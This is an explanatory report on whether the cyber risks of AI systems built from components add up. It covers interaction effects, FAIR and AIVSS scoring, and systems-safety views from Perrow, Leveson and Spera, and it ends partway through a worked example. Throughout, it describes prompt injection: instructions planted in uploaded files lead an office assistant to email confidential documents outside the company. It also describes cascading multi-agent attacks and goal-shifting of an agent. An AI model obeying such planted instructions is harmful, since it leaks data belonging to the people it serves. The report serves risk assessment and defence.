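# Whether cyber risks add up in systems built from AI components

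## What it means for risks to add up

A cyber risk assessment estimates what harm could come to an organisation through its computer systems, and how likely that harm is. Most systems are too large to assess all at once, so assessors usually divide them into parts, judge each part, and combine the judgements into a rating for the whole. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, calls that last step *risk aggregation*. Its glossary describes this as combining several risks into one to understand the overall risk better.

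Doubts about judging a system's safety from the safety of its parts are older than the current wave of AI. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) quotes John A. Thomas, president of the systems engineers' society INCOSE, who warned in 2013 that specialists tend to focus on building safe parts, when a safe system also needs those parts to interact safely. Machine-learning models have intensified the dispute. A language model, the tools it can use and the filter that protects it may each pass their own tests, but researchers disagree about how much those results show about the assembled product. Some of the disagreement is about wording, since "the risks don't add up" can mean at least four different things.

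### A running example

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant for office work. A language model reads and writes text, guided by a prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes for it. A document store holds contracts, price lists and personnel files, and returns the passages that match a query. A memory keeps notes from earlier conversations, and an email tool sends messages. An input filter, itself a small machine-learning model, blocks incoming text that resembles an attack. Each of these, including the prompt, is a component, meaning a part that somebody can assess separately.

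An employee asks the assistant to send a customer the current price list. Ordinary software combines the request, the relevant notes and the matching passages into one long text and passes it to the model. The model returns a command to search or to send, the software carries it out and gives the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. An agent is a model that plans and acts through tools like this, instead of only answering. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages, share state or hand each other work.

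The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses the word in this broad sense. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves it for the loop that calls the model and handles its commands. The broad sense suits a security assessment better because prompts and memory can also carry an attack. A harness may also load skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can find and load for a particular task.

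Prompt injection is the most important attack on such an assistant. An attacker writes an instruction into a document or an email, the assistant reads the text while doing an ordinary task, and the model follows the instruction as if it came from an employee. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the weakness arises because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that the usual defences try to add this distinction on top of the model. The NCSC suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

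NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines risk as a function of the harm an event would do and how likely it is, and ties information security risk to the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the office assistant, a cyber loss could be a personnel file that reaches an outsider, a false account number in the memory that sends a payment to the wrong account, or a morning when nobody can use the assistant because an attacker has flooded it with requests. A mistake about the canteen's opening hours that no attacker caused is a product fault and falls outside this report's subject.

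### Adding, and what is left over

Additive aggregation means estimating a system's risk by summing the risks or scores of its parts, sometimes with weights. A theorem justifies this when risk means expected loss, which is the average cost over all the ways a year might go. The expected total then equals the sum of the expected parts. If leaks cost a company an average of £10,000 a year and outages £2,000, together they cost an average of £12,000 a year, whether or not leaks and outages tend to happen in the same week.

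In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of AI catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state that losses can be added only if they are in the same units, cover the same period, and are not counted twice. Much of the later dispute depends on their caution that interaction can change the component losses themselves. Assessors therefore have to estimate each loss inside the working system and cannot simply carry over a figure from a scenario that treats the part in isolation.

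Epidemiologists developed a measure for pairs of exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, that applies directly to the error in the carried-over figures. As an example, suppose the office assistant is changed in two ways. Customers and suppliers can now upload files to the document store, and the assistant can email outside addresses without an employee's approval. The risk, R, is the probability that a confidential document leaks within a year. R has two digits, the first for uploads and the second for unapproved email, with 1 meaning present and 0 absent. The figures in this example are invented.

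| | Staff approve outside email | No approval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff files only | R00 = 1% | R01 = 4% |
| Outsiders can upload | R10 = 3% | R11 = 20% |

Uploads alone add 2 percentage points to the baseline of 1%, and unapproved email alone adds 3. If the effects simply added, both changes together would give 1 + 2 + 3 = 6%. The actual risk is 20%. The interaction effect is the remaining 14 points, which VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write as:

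I = R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 = 20 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 14

R00 is added back at the end because each single-change figure already includes the baseline, so subtracting both removes it twice. The leftover here clearly comes from an attack that needs both changes. Uploads give an attacker somewhere to plant an instruction, and unapproved email gives the attacker a way to get documents out. The formula gives only the size of the leftover, so finding the cause requires someone to trace what happened.

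In the starkest cases, each change is harmless alone. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose prompt lists the members of an authorised group and whose memory lists bank accounts, under a rule that the group may use the accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the memory. Either update is safe by itself, but together they give Bob access to an account he should not be able to use. This is a compositional failure, a security violation that occurs when components are combined even though each passed its own check. In the table, three cells would be zero and the fourth would contain all of the risk.

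### The answer depends on the scale

The true risk of 20% is 14 points higher than adding the two effects would predict. It is also higher than multiplying them would predict, which is another reasonable way to combine them. Uploads triple the baseline risk and unapproved email quadruples it, so multiplying gives a twelvefold increase, to 12%. The two changes therefore make each other worse on either scale.

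The direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for people with both. The last figure is above the 1.51% that addition predicts but below the roughly 5.8% that multiplication predicts, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. Whenever two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Saying only that the components of an AI system "interact" therefore adds almost nothing to saying that more than one of them affects the risk.

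VanderWeele and Knol recommend always reporting the additive measure when results will inform decisions, because it reflects the number of cases. Their reasoning also applies to the office assistant. If R11 were 12%, there would be no multiplicative interaction, and restoring the approval step would divide the risk by four with or without uploads. But it would prevent leaks at about three in a hundred companies that do not allow uploads (from 4% to 1%) and about nine in a hundred that do (from 12% to 3%). A regulator that could help only one group should help the companies that allow uploads, which the ratio does not show because it is the same for both groups. In this report, "interaction effect" without qualification therefore means the additive measure.

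Interaction can also lower risk. Suppose an assistant without an email tool has a leak risk of 1%, and adding the tool raises it to 4%. Adding an approval step for email without the tool leaves the risk at 1%, because there is nothing to approve. With both, the risk is 1.5%. The interaction effect is 1.5 − 4 − 1 + 1 = −2.5 percentage points. Many safeguards reduce risk only when something dangerous is present, so an assessor who scores them alone will miss their value.

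### Four meanings of "non-additive"

Overlap is the mildest reason a simple sum of risks can be wrong. If an attacker has a 3% chance of causing a leak through an uploaded file and an independent 4% chance of doing so with a stolen password, the chance of at least one leak is 6.88%. The simple sum is 7% because it double-counts the cases in which both attacks succeed. This error always overstates the risk, and it stays small while the probabilities are small. It can grow large, however. Ten independent routes at 10% each sum to 100%, although the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. A better formula corrects the error without any new testing.

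Some loss events exist only in the combination, as with Bob and the bank account. The separate risk figures don't include them, so no formula for combining those figures can account for them, and somebody has to examine the components together. NIST makes a similar point about ordinary systems in its risk assessment guide. An attacker can exploit some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, so the guide rates analyzing a set of vulnerabilities above analyzing each one separately.

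Parts can also fail together because they share a flaw, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the input filter misses one malicious document in ten, and the model follows the instructions in one in ten of the malicious documents it receives. If the failures are independent, one malicious document in a hundred defeats both. If the filter and the model derive from the same underlying model and the same wording fools both, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Two departments that each face a 5% chance of losing £1 million in a year have an expected total loss of £100,000 whether or not their assistants share a flaw. But the chance of losing £2 million that year is 0.25% if the failures are independent and 5% if they always coincide. Adding the expected losses gives the correct average but doesn't show the chance of both losses in one year, which the company might not survive.

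A correct sum can also become wrong within months as the assistant's memory fills up, staff connect new tools, and attackers change their methods. NIST calls the attackers' part of this "threat shifting". Adversaries who notice a safeguard may wait, pick an easier target, put in more resources or switch to another kind of attack. The interaction formula compares configurations under one set of conditions, so when conditions change, all four figures may need measuring again.

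### Emergent, adaptive and non-linear risk

The terms "non-linear", "emergent" and "adaptive" often appear together, and each is more useful as a claim that could be false of a particular system than as part of a definition. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a policy paper on AI regulation, treats all three properties as defining characteristics of AI in real use. If they hold by definition, no measurement could count against them, and they cannot help anyone tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

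Emergent risk is risk in a whole system that no assessment of its separate parts reveals. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly define emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises through interaction and can't be deduced from the individual components. Assessors could test the office assistant for emergent risk by first predicting, from component tests alone, which losses will occur and how often. If the assembled assistant then produces only those losses, at roughly the predicted rates, the claim of emergence fails for the conditions tested. An interaction effect need not be emergent, since a report on the email tool might already warn that combining it with outsiders' files is dangerous.

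The word "emergent" also has a weaker sense, which causes confusion. When NIST announced its revised engineering guidance, it described security as an emergent property of a system, and the guidance explains that a system's properties emerge from its parts and the relationships among them. Well-behaved systems also have emergent properties in this sense, so the term does not imply hidden danger.

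Adaptive risk changes because attackers, or the system itself, respond to what has happened. To check for this, the company could log attacks for some months before and after it installs a new filter. If attackers keep sending the same attacks at the same targets, and the assistant's behaviour has not changed in response, the risk has not adapted to the filter. If leaks increase because the company has hired more people, the risk has changed over time without adapting.

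Risk is non-linear when it changes out of proportion to the change in its cause, for example at a threshold. The company could test for this by letting uploads rise from 100 files a week to 200 and then 300, and measuring the risk of a leak at each level. Equal increases in risk would be evidence against non-linearity over that range. An on-off comparison like the table above cannot show whether risk is non-linear, because a straight line fits any two points. Interaction does not imply non-linearity either. Risk might rise in a straight line with uploads, but more steeply where nobody approves the email.

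There are three competing positions on how to assess systems like this one. The first is that assessors can add component risks if they are careful about units, overlap and shared causes. The second is that risk belongs to the whole system and assessors can't calculate it from scores for isolated parts. This is close to the system-level view in *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure. The third is that engineers can make components safe to combine by controlling how they can affect one another.

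## The case for adding up component risks

Careful defenders of adding component risks add expected losses, not test results or the probabilities that individual parts will fail. Expected losses add up correctly however the losses depend on one another. This makes the position stronger than it looks beside the example of Bob and the bank account, where two harmless updates together gave him access he should not have had.

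### Why the sum comes out right

Imagine a list of every way the coming year could go. In a possible year ω, which has probability p(ω), the company loses L₁(ω) to leaks and L₂(ω) to outages. Its expected total loss is:

Σ p(ω) × [L₁(ω) + L₂(ω)] = Σ p(ω) × L₁(ω) + Σ p(ω) × L₂(ω)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from leaks plus the expected loss from outages. It follows from the left-hand side just by multiplying out a bracket, so the equation holds even if leaks and outages are not independent.

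Interaction effects do not break the theorem either. In the invented example of the office assistant, the risk of a leak was 20% a year, and 14 points of it came from an attack that needed both outside uploads and unapproved email. Suppose a leak costs £100,000 and happens at most once a year. An assessor can give the combined attack its own row:

| Route to a leak | Chance in a year | Expected loss |
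|---|---|---|
| Open before either change | 1% | £1,000 |
| Opened by uploads alone | 2% | £2,000 |
| Opened by unapproved email alone | 3% | £3,000 |
| Needs both changes | 14% | £14,000 |
| Total | 20% | £20,000 |

The total is exact even though most of the risk comes from an interaction. The theorem does not require each row to belong to a single component.

Adding up the risks works only if the list covers every loss event of the whole system and somebody estimates each one inside the working system. Critics of additive aggregation accept the theorem but question whether assessors meet these conditions. An assessor who works from separate reports on the document store and the email tool may leave out the fourth row and so report £6,000 instead of £20,000.

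Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) support putting numbers on AI risk, but in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* they reject methods that simply add the failure probabilities of individual components, because AI risks often come from interactions between components, users and surroundings. They want to quantify risk with better models of those dependencies instead. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the losses of the whole system and does not justify adding the failure rates of its parts.

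Adding up component risks is practical because there are far fewer components than configurations to assess. A product with ten optional components has 45 pairs of components but 1,024 possible configurations. Few companies could test every configuration, and the number doubles with each new component. Expressing risks in money also lets a board compare a leak from the assistant with a warehouse fire. Touzet and colleagues add that quantitative estimates are easier than qualitative ratings to break into factors and to combine across related risks. Finally, different people own different parts. The supplier of the email tool can see how much it has to improve from its share of a total, but not from a single rating for the whole assistant.

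### From attacks to money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, produces estimates that can go straight into such a sum. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, an industry standard for the method, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. An analysis starts from one loss event that people can count, such as "an outsider obtains a confidential contract through an instruction planted in an uploaded file". With invented figures, it might run as follows:

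1. Outsiders upload 200 files a year and 5% of the files carry an attack, which makes ten attacks a year.
2. Each attack has a 4% chance of succeeding, so the company should expect 0.4 losses a year. FAIR calls this 4% the *vulnerability*, the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls.
3. Each loss costs £15,000 to investigate and £25,000 in legal fees, or £40,000 in total.
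4. The expected loss is 0.4 × £40,000 = £16,000 a year.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the companion standard, The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, recommends ranges or probability distributions instead of single values. The analyst might put the number of attacks between 4 and 30 a year and the cost between £10,000 and £200,000. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses.

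The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lists several ways to summarise that spread: the average, the most likely value, the chance of exceeding a given loss, and the largest and smallest simulated losses. Only the averages are safe to add. Suppose a company faces twenty independent loss events, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year. The most likely loss from each event is zero, so adding these values gives a total of zero, but the chance that at least one event happens is about 64%. Extreme losses are not safe to add either, which matters most when many firms suffer losses at once.

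FAIR also needs an assumption that the theorem does not. The Open Group's taxonomy assumes that the risk factors are independent, and multiplying an average frequency by an average cost is generally correct only if the two do not rise and fall together. Suppose that in half of all years the company suffers one successful attack costing £10,000, and in the other half skilled attackers succeed three times at £30,000 each. The average frequency is two and the average of the two costs is £20,000, so multiplying gives £40,000 a year. The true average is (£10,000 + £90,000) ÷ 2 = £50,000. The analyst can correct this by treating ordinary and skilled attackers as separate scenarios, which cost an average of £5,000 and £45,000 a year, and adding them, because average losses can be added even when the scenarios are dependent.

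### Scoring one flaw at a time

Full loss estimates take time, and security teams may have hundreds of known flaws to rank. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Under version 4.0, an assessor records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. The assessor then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for other systems that the damage reaches. A calculator turns these answers into a score, which is critical at 9.0 or more, high from 7.0 to 8.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9 and low from 0.1 to 3.9. The ratings for other systems let the score reflect some knock-on damage, but the base score does not measure how many attacks to expect or what they would cost.

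OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, adapted this approach to AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from March 2026, starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The first term is how far the score can still rise before it reaches the top of the scale. The ten factors are the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. Each gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical.

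OWASP works through a cascading failure in which an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer-facing agent. That agent passes the message on, and other agents further down the line fall into error states. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, which leaves 2.9 points of room. Six factors get the full mark: autonomy, language, context, unpredictability, opacity and links to other agents. The other four get half marks, so the sum is 8. With the usual multiplier of 0.97:

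uplift = 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25

The total of 9.35 rounds up to 9.4, and the flaw moves from high to critical. The last step multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, which is 1 here because the example assumes weak or no mitigation. Strong, tested mitigation would reduce the factor to 0.67, its lower limit, and the score to 6.3. OWASP describes this limit as provisional and open to revision as organisations report their results.

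The method takes some of the agent's surroundings into account when scoring a single flaw. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant. The underlying flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, and an assessor who looked only at that score would probably have left it until last, but the agent's features raise the score to 7.1. In such cases OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or its memory, because a patch alone would not help much.

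But AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time and has no rule for combining several into a rating for the system. It also treats the ten factors as if they did not affect one another. In the cascade example, each full mark adds 2.9 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.28 points, whatever the values of the other nine factors. OWASP's guidance lists autonomy, links to other agents, unpredictability and opacity as the factors that matter most for cascading failures, but the formula gives them the same weight as the other six. If the agent had no links to other agents, the factor sum would fall to 7 and the score to 9.1, the same as if it had stopped using natural language. A careful assessor would also reduce the CVSS score, since there would be no other agents to damage, but the equation for the uplift does not make that correction.

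### Scores that rank but do not add

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across findings. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. A step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and to act on the severity band.

The same objection applies to sums. Suppose one product has two flaws that each score 6, for a total of 12, and another has flaws that score 9 and 2, for a total of 11. If flaws with scores of 2, 6 and 9 cost an average of £1,000, £10,000 and £500,000 a year, the first product has the higher total score but an expected loss of £20,000, compared with £501,000 for the second. An ordinal scale is compatible with any costs that rise with the score, so the totals can't show which product has the higher expected loss.

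The inputs of AIVSS have the same problem. The formula gives half a mark for an agent's move from no autonomy to limited autonomy and another half for its move from limited to full autonomy, but nothing establishes that the two moves matter equally. More elaborate arithmetic cannot supply this missing information. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combines likelihood and impact with adjustments for context, governance, technical exposure and deployment, then applies Bayesian aggregation and Monte Carlo simulation. The result is still a composite score, and adding such scores together would need its own justification.

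Defenders of additive aggregation can accept all of this, because their theorem concerns losses in money, where £2,000 is twice £1,000. The ordinal objection is one of the arguments for FAIR. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* describes how the security team at the Swiss telecoms company found bias and ambiguity in its coloured risk charts, including uncertainty about what "red" or "high" meant. Moving to money means that somebody has to estimate amounts for which there may be little data. The Open Group recommends widening the range until the analyst can defend it. An estimate of £5,000 to £200,000 a year is vague, but later losses can show it to be wrong more easily than they can a score of 7.3. Touzet and colleagues also support quantification, but they warn that people tend to give precise-looking numbers more weight than the evidence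 deserves.

### Dividing a risk budget

If a company decides how much expected loss it can accept, it still has to decide how much each part may contribute. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, published in November, propose a way of doing this continuously for an AI system in use. They define risk as expected loss and divide it among three components:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the three are causally independent, or that anyone can work out each share from the system's behaviour alone. Where components interact, their method divides the effect of the interaction among the three shares, in proportions that depend on how the analyst calibrates the ratings. They call the formula a deliberately restricted first approximation, to which others could add tools, human oversight and, where appropriate, interaction terms.

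CENTRY estimates each component's share of the risk while the system is running. Its software treats the AI system as a black box and predicts the next exchange between the system and its surroundings. It then uses the gap between prediction and outcome to update a probability distribution for each component's risk. If a component's risk rating rises too high, the software can restrict the data, hardware or model concerned. This answers half of the critics' complaint, because the estimates come from a working system rather than from tests of separate parts. The guarantees that Banerjee and Raju prove require, among other conditions, that the ratings be well calibrated to the true risks.

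Budgets add up in the same way. Suppose a company accepts £10,000 of expected loss a year and allows £4,000 for data, £2,000 for hardware and £4,000 for the model. The CENTRY estimates are £3,000, £2,000 and £4,000, so every component is within its limit and the total of £9,000 is within the budget. But if the ratings have missed £3,000 of risk from interactions between components, the true risk is £12,000. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that, to guarantee the whole system stays within budget, the company must also budget for any amount by which the true risk exceeds the sum, but their formula does not give the size of that amount.

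Absorbing the interaction has another drawback. In the office assistant example, the 14 points of interaction could go to uploads, to unapproved email or to both. An even split gives uploads 2 + 7 = 9 points and email 3 + 7 = 10, and with the baseline of 1 they make the correct total of 20. But banning uploads would cut the risk by 16 points, from 20% to 4%, rather than the 9 a manager might expect, because it would also remove the combined attack. Banning unapproved email would cut the risk by 17 points. The shares are a fair way to divide responsibility for the current total, but they poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

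### Assumptions that others can change

Defenders of component-based estimates often claim that a model with explicit assumptions lets other people find and fix its errors, not that its numbers are right. The best examples come from work on how much AI helps attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a December report led by SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack. They range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large firms and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

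Each model estimates annual losses in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. AI can raise all four. If it raised each by only 20%, the expected loss would roughly double, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. Within a scenario, the effects on these factors therefore multiply rather than add.

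Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They represent the steps as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. An attack succeeds only if every step does. For example, if half of all attackers get into a network, 60% of those reach the main server, and 80% of those encrypt it, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%.

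The models do not treat these steps as fully independent, because experts estimate each one assuming the previous step succeeded. The estimates also depend on how well the attacker's AI performs on a benchmark, which accounts for some of the reasons several steps might become easier together. The models leave out everything else about the earlier steps. They treat an attacker who breaks in quietly the same as one who sets off alarms, although the second will probably find the next step harder.

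Where an attacker can use alternative techniques, the models assume that success with one is fully independent of success with another. If one technique works 30% of the time and another 20%, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 44%. But if only attackers who succeed with the first are skilled enough to succeed with the second, the chance is 30%. The models also leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

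*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how later versions could relax these assumptions. If the attacker's skill affects several steps, an analyst can add skill to the network as a shared cause. If the steps tend to succeed together for reasons nobody can identify, the analyst can use a copula, a mathematical function that links probabilities without changing the individual ones. The cyber models leave copulas out for simplicity. Either change would alter only part of the calculation, whereas a critic of an overall "high" rating has no specific part to change.

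So far the numbers are weak evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and a language model simulating five experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The results show higher expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers use the best AI systems of October 2025. In the ransomware scenario, where both sets of estimates exist, the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the language model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and their work supports the case for explicit models far more than it supports any particular total.

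### Events missing from the list

A sum of risks can leave out an important event even if it is correct for every event it includes. Murray and colleagues began with about 560 combinations of attacker, target and method and chose nine scenarios, partly by favouring attacks that were already common. They acknowledge that entirely new AI-enabled attacks would need a different approach. They also had trouble accounting for connections between scenarios. In one of the nine, criminals steal passwords and sell them, so much of the damage happens only after a buyer uses them in another attack. They model the theft in detail but estimate this later damage more roughly.

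One reply is to include an estimate for whatever the analyst has missed. In a Bayesian network, a "leak" term represents unlisted routes to the same result. If two independent techniques work 30% and 20% of the time, and there is a 5% chance of success by some unlisted route, the total chance of success is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 46.8%, instead of 44%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. Choosing a better value is difficult because there is little evidence about routes that nobody has identified. The term also covers only new routes to a listed loss, not new kinds of loss.

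A more convincing reply is that no method can put a figure on an event that nobody has imagined. People who test the whole system also find only the failures that their tests provoke. An explicit list at least lets an outsider point to a missing row, and analysts can check the total against actual losses. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage, and the analysts know they have to review it if real losses don't rise. This check works well for frequent losses such as phishing, but if the list omits a rare combination of components, analysts may not find out until it causes a loss.

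Even an incomplete list gives a minimum for the expected loss, provided its figures are right for the working system. Losses cannot be negative, so a missing event can only raise the total. If a company can bear expected losses of £10,000 a year and its list adds up to £15,000, it can conclude that the assistant is too risky, whatever the list leaves out. It could not conclude from a total of £6,000 that the assistant is safe, because the list may omit the attack that needs both uploads and unapproved email.

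## The case that risk belongs to the whole system

An assessor can add a row for the attack that needs both uploads and unapproved email only after examining the two together. By the same reasoning, supporters of treating risk as a property of the whole system argue that assessors learn which losses are possible, and how likely they are, by studying how the parts work together, and that scores for isolated parts omit this information. Safety researchers developed the argument decades ago to explain accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft.

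### Roots in accident research

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. None of the faults in that accident was extraordinary by itself. The main feedwater pumps stopped, and valves left shut after maintenance blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Cooling water drained away while the operators, who believed the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency supply.

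Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, and a university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they follow from the system's structure, not that they happen often. He also warned that extra safety devices can make things worse because they add interactions.

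The office assistant has both properties to some degree. Price lists, old notes and an attacker's instructions all reach the model as one text, so a supplier's file can affect an email in ways nobody planned. If the assistant sends email immediately, nobody has time to notice the change before it goes out. An approval step loosens the coupling but doesn't simplify the interactions.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that interactions cause accidents but thinks engineers can prevent them. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding had probably registered as a touchdown, and that the software then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software had both met their specifications. In Leveson's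 terms, the system failed to enforce the constraint that the engines must keep running until touchdown.

Her method for finding such failures in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Applied to the office assistant, it might go like this:

1. The analysts choose a loss to prevent, such as an outsider obtaining a contract, and identify the dangerous situation that precedes it: the assistant is about to send confidential text outside the company.
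2. They draw who controls what. Employees instruct the assistant, the assistant commands the email tool, and administrators set permissions. The drawing also shows what feedback each controller receives.
3. For every command, they ask whether harm could come from giving it, from not giving it, from giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. "Send" is unsafe if the email quotes a contract to an outsider. "Ask for approval" is unsafe if it comes after the email has gone.
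4. They look for reasons why a controller might do this. The assistant may have a false picture of who wants the email, because an instruction in an uploaded file looks like an employee's request.

The analysts found the combined attack by working backwards from the loss, without assuming that any component is broken. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and a team that draws the control structure inaccurately may miss the attack. Leveson distrusts probabilities for software and for interactions nobody has seen before. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a company choose between two fixes when it can afford only one.

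### Recent versions for AI

Paz applied similar reasoning to AI regulation in December 2025, using an invented scenario. A regulator places strict duties on high-risk hiring software. Firms respond by splitting one system into a pre-filter, a recommender and a human review, each of which falls below the threshold for those duties. Auditors find nothing wrong with the individual pieces, but together the pieces still discriminate. The same could happen in security if a company divided its office assistant into an agent that reads files, one that summarises them and one that sends email, and then had each assessed separately.

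Paz concludes that the failure of risk-based regulation is "ontological" rather than "epistemic", meaning that regulators are mistaken about what kind of thing risk is and better measurement will not help. The scenario does not support so strong a conclusion. An auditor who compared the applicants with the people who got jobs would detect the discrimination. That comparison would measure the output of the whole hiring process instead of its pieces, but it would still measure risk.

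One risk that Darius and colleagues, writing in the same month, identify is that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They use the computer scientist John Rushby's distinction between two ways this can happen. Components may interact along a path that nobody anticipated, as when a note in the office assistant's memory changes the address to which a later email goes. Or they may behave unexpectedly along a known path, as when the document store passes text to the model as intended, but the text contains an attacker's instruction. A complete diagram of the connections between components would reveal only the unanticipated path. Most of the study's evidence comes from earlier literature and from imagined scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare, so it shows how such failures could arise but not how often they do.

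*SoK*, the review of AI in critical infrastructure by researchers at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, divides system-level risk into five dimensions. Its main example is an electricity company that uses a supplier's AI assistant to help its control room:

| Dimension | In the electricity example |
|---|---|
| Capability emergence: what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do | An attacker uses AI to tailor false information to the company |
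| Infiltration pathways: how an attack enters through data, models or suppliers | The attacker corrupts a document source that the assistant consults |
| Cross-system propagation: how a failure spreads | Other tools reuse the false information, and neighbouring systems come under strain |
| Control authority: who really decides | A tired operator accepts an unsafe switching action because it looks routine |
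| Response capacity: whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover | The company and its supplier are unsure who is responsible, so the diagnosis takes longer |

An assessor could label the corrupted source "data poisoning" and score it, but the score would not show whether the lights go out, which also depends on the operator, the other tools and the supplier. For the same reason, *SoK* recommends measuring the time from the start of an incident to its containment, not just detector speed. If a detector raises an alarm in two seconds but staff need three hours to agree on what to do, cutting the detection time to one second will make almost no difference.

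The case for whole-system risk depends most on evidence about cross-system propagation, which is where it is thinnest. The reviewers kept 226 sources and assigned each to one or more dimensions, including 157 to capability emergence but only 23 to cross-system propagation. They describe the evidence on propagation as comparatively sparse, and caution that these counts reflect how much people have published, not how often incidents happen.

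### Spera's theorem

The most precise version of the argument is a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026). The paper models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. A capability is something the system can do, such as search for flights. Each rule specifies capabilities that together produce others, and it applies only when all its inputs are present. This structure is called a directed hypergraph. The capabilities are its nodes, and each rule is an arrow that can start from several nodes at once. Spera works at Minerva CQ, a California company, and has a provisional patent on the method.

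To find everything a system can do, an analyst starts with the set of capabilities it already has, A, and applies the rules in rounds:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in Cᵢ

When a round adds nothing new, the analyst stops. The final set is the *closure* of A, or cl(A). Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris and begins with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile:

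| Round | Inputs now present | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules |
| 2 | Profile, flight search and hotel search | Find the best price |
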